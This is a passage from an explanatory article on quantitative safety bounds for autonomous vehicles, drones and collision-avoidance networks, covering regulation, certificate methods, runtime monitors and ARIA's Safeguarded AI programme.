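Serious injuries are more common, so bounding their rate takes fewer miles. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause a serious injury or death than human drivers have in the same areas, and 82% fewer that cause any injury. The published figures imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where the human rate predicts 58. If such crashes occur independently at a constant rate, three in 271.3 million miles show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.029 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Like a PAC guarantee,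 this result has a limit on failure and a confidence level, and it requires no model of traffic.

Waymo notes that the comparison covers only surface streets, that the cities in the data have little snow, and that police records miss some human crashes. It corrects for the missing crashes only in the comparison that covers all injuries. IIHS, an institute that American insurers fund, provides a separate check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

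The mileage also combines many software releases. A new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without causing a serious crash to show, on its own record, that it causes them less often than people do. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this might take only weeks, but the release would already be on the road. Waymo therefore uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and checks that process afterwards against the crash data. A joint bound would belong in the safety case, because a verifier can compute it before the release's first journey.

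### What regulators ask for

The UN's vehicle rules follow the same division. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers of automated driving systems will need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and that their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes records of the negotiations, reports that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley likewise finds no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach.

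The draft standard requires automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. This leaves manufacturers to decide how to measure such a driver. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that they explain their method, and accepts both comparing the system with a reference driver and assessing its behaviour.

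One of the new instruments, a regulation for approving vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months.

Under the EU's existing approval rules, the European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This differs from the UN's comparison because average human driving includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's crash data are more relevant to the EU's comparison than to the UN's.

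EU manufacturers must also submit their acceptance criteria and demonstrate that they meet them. As adopted in 2022, the technical annex gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion and allows other measures. It does not specify a confidence level. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence by driving alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death.

Two industry standards allow similar flexibility. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no numerical pass mark. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even when no component has failed. It requires the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria and validation targets. A target can be a failure rate that the manufacturer must demonstrate at a chosen confidence level.

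The closest match to a PAC guarantee is in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning calls for applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. These bounds limit how much worse a trained model can perform on new data than on its training data, normally with confidence 1 − δ. However, they concern the model's errors. A network that rarely errs could still crash a drone if its few errors occur close to a wall, so an applicant would also need a closed-loop bound.

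A joint bound can therefore support an application under any of these frameworks, but the applicant has to justify the threshold, and the bound alone would not be enough for approval.

### A collision-avoidance network

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, computed such a closed-loop bound for an aviation task. Their neural networks, loosely based on the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, tell an aircraft when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X systems choose advice from a very large table, which a neural network can replace using about a thousandth of the storage.

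The failure to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The state consists of the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, and the previous advice. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the states into cells, and use a verification program to find every piece of advice that the network could give in each cell.
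2. Work backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each cell, assume the worst possible advice, and for each random acceleration, assume that the aircraft move to the worst cell they could reach.
3. Split the cells where these assumptions make the most difference, and repeat.

Every assumption can only raise the estimated failure probability, so the result is an upper bound on the true one. In a simplified version with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, using 340,000 cells gave a useless bound of 1. With 12 million cells, the bound for the same network fell to 0.0268.

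For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the horizontal conflict. In level flight it is below 0.0473. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. Through this work, the team also found a mistake in how they had generated the networks, which they might otherwise have overlooked.

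The 0.0605 figure applies to each encounter, so it is not an accident rate. If such encounters happened once in 10,000 flight hours, the bound would be about six near mid-air collisions per million flight hours. The encounter rate needs separate evidence, and an error in it would change the final figure by the same factor.

The bound also depends on the model of the pilots. In this model, the aircraft receiving the advice responds one second late and accelerates against the advice 20% of the time, which is a cautious assumption. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all with equal probability each second. A pilot who keeps descending towards the conflict does not fit that pattern, so the bound may not hold in that encounter.

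### When the modelled noise is wrong

The main objection to all bounds that assume a noise distribution is that real noise does not follow it. A bound of 0.95 proved for simulated gusts may therefore not hold in real wind. Sampling recorded gusts helps if future gusts come from the same distribution, but a new building upwind can change that distribution.

An inaccurate wind model can weaken the joint bound, and the total variation distance between the real and modelled disturbances limits by how much. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is η, the real and modelled disturbances can be paired so that they differ at any given step with probability at most η. Over the drone's 6,600 steps, they then differ at least once with probability at most 6,600η, so the joint bound falls by at most 6,600η. To limit the loss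 to 0.01, η must be below about 1.5 in a million, and no realistic set of recordings could show that the wind model is that accurate.

This calculation is arguably too pessimistic, because it treats any difference in the wind as a failed mission, while a certificate is affected only through the average of V. Suppose that, from any state in the box, the next value of V differs by at most 0.01β between the most and least favourable gusts possible in one step, where β is the level V must reach before the drone leaves. A distance of η then changes the average by at most 0.01βη. With η = 0.0001, the bound on leaving rises by 0.006 over 6,000 steps, compared with 0.6 for the hover alone in the direct calculation. The verifier can include this correction in the stay bound from the start. In the reach stage, a certificate that falls faster than necessary can tolerate some of the error.

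The verifier can also prove the bound for a set of models, as in the earlier example of a drone whose mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Other methods do this by considering every noise distribution within some distance of the recorded one. The objection then applies to the set, which may still be too small, and enlarging it lowers the bound.

A third reply is to make people responsible for checking the model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan of the same British programme, proposes that teams of humans audit the mathematical models the proofs depend on. This requires models that people can read. For example, an auditor may notice that a wind model has no downdraughts, which checking the inequalities would not show.

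These replies make a bound less fragile, but they cannot justify very small failure probabilities on their own. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the drone would then fail on 10% of missions. That possibility adds 0.001 to the overall failure probability. Improving the certificate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ would barely reduce the total, so the next effort should go into testing the model. The 1% is the reviewer's judgement and is separate from the confidence shortfall.

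### Recovering a guarantee after a local change

Sometimes the operator knows where the model has become wrong, such as when a crane goes up beside the landing site and disturbs the air around it. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) show in *VeRecycle* how to recover part of a reach-avoid guarantee without knowing anything about the new dynamics, as long as they differ from the model only within a known region.

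The method treats the whole changed region as if it were unsafe. Let C be the original certificate, with values of at most 1 at the start, and let m be its lowest value in the changed region. The system cannot enter that region unless C reaches m, and until then the old dynamics apply. By Ville's inequality, the probability of getting there is at most 1/m. If the original success probability was ρ, the recovered one is

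min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

If the drone's approach certificate is at least 20 everywhere near the crane, the reach bound falls from 0.97 to 0.95 and the joint bound falls from 0.95 to 0.93, assuming the arrival deadline needs no separate correction. If m is 1 or less, the formula provides no guarantee. Such a low m is likely when the change affects the starting area or the normal flight path, where the certificate is low.

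Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate cannot give a higher guarantee that holds for every possible change in the region. In their example, a robot moves between rooms in a warehouse, and its certificate guarantees safe passage from room 4 to room 5 with probability 0.88. When an obstacle appears in room 2, which is not on the robot's route, the guarantee falls to 0.70, although the true probability may hardly have changed. The certificate had low values in room 2, which the robot almost never enters, because nobody had trained it to be high there.

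A controller made of several policies can also change its route. When water spills in room 2, the guarantee for the robot's usual route from room 0 to room 8 drops to zero because it passes through that room. The program recalculates the bound for every leg and finds another route, with a guarantee of at least 0.33. It reuses the existing policies and certificates, so it needs no new training.

Lutz and colleagues tested changes in seven different rooms and compared three ways of restoring the guarantee for the whole journey.

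| Method | Average guarantee | Change next to the destination | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Further training of the old certificates | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| New certificates from scratch | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Certifying a single leg from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle reduced the computation about a thousandfold. An operator could therefore run VeRecycle first and retrain only if the recovered bound is too low.

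The same reasoning applies to a hovering drone. If disturbed air affects only the outer part of the drone's box, where V is at least half its exit level, the bound on the probability of leaving the box doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. The reasoning gives no bound if the dynamics change at the centre of the box, or if they change everywhere, as they would with a heavier payload or a windier season.

### Monitors and backup controllers

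An operator may not hear about every change, so the drone should also check its model in flight. A runtime monitor does this by comparing sensor measurements with the model's predictions. Suppose that, under the model, the wind speed changes by more than 3 m/s in one step with probability 0.001. A 60-second approach would then contain 0.6 such changes on average, and only about one approach in 2,500 would contain five or more. A monitor that raises the alarm at five would therefore rarely give a false alarm.

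The certificate V provides another test of the model. V starts the approach at 1 or below, so by Ville's inequality it should reach 10 on at most one approach in ten. If it reaches 10 on eight of the first twenty flights, the model is almost certainly wrong, since the chance of this under a correct model is about 0.0004. The operator can learn this without a crash. But a small error in the wind model could go unnoticed for many flights, so a lack of high values does not prove that the bound still holds.

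An alarm is useful only if the drone can respond safely, such as by climbing away and landing in an open field. The backup controller that does this needs its own bound that holds from every state in which it may take over, just as the hover needs one that holds from every arrival state.

With a good backup, a modest bound on the main controller can support a much stronger claim about crashes. Suppose the monitor hands over on at most 5% of missions, the backup crashes after at most one handover in 1,000, and at most one mission in 20,000 ends in a crash without a handover. The crash probability is then at most

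0.05 × 0.001 + 0.00005 = 0.0001

At this level, the chance of a crash in 100 missions is near 1%. Half of that risk comes from crashes that the monitor misses, so improving the backup alone could at best halve the total. The engineer also has to show that a gust that makes the main controller fail does not make the backup fail too, because the bound of one crash in 1,000 handovers must hold in the weather in which handovers happen.

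### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In Dalrymple's 2024 plan, quantitative guarantees were central to approving AI systems. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system operate only after proving that it met its specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of serious harm. The plan was to demonstrate the approach in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains, and for at least one organisation to use such a system in real operations.

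The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects continue. Its applied work now focuses on cybersecurity.

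Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the revised plan in May 2026. The plan still includes the methods behind reach-and-stay bounds. Ammann lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates that the tools should handle, and describes future control systems in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller jointly provide one guarantee. But Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will offer another round of funding for applications before then.
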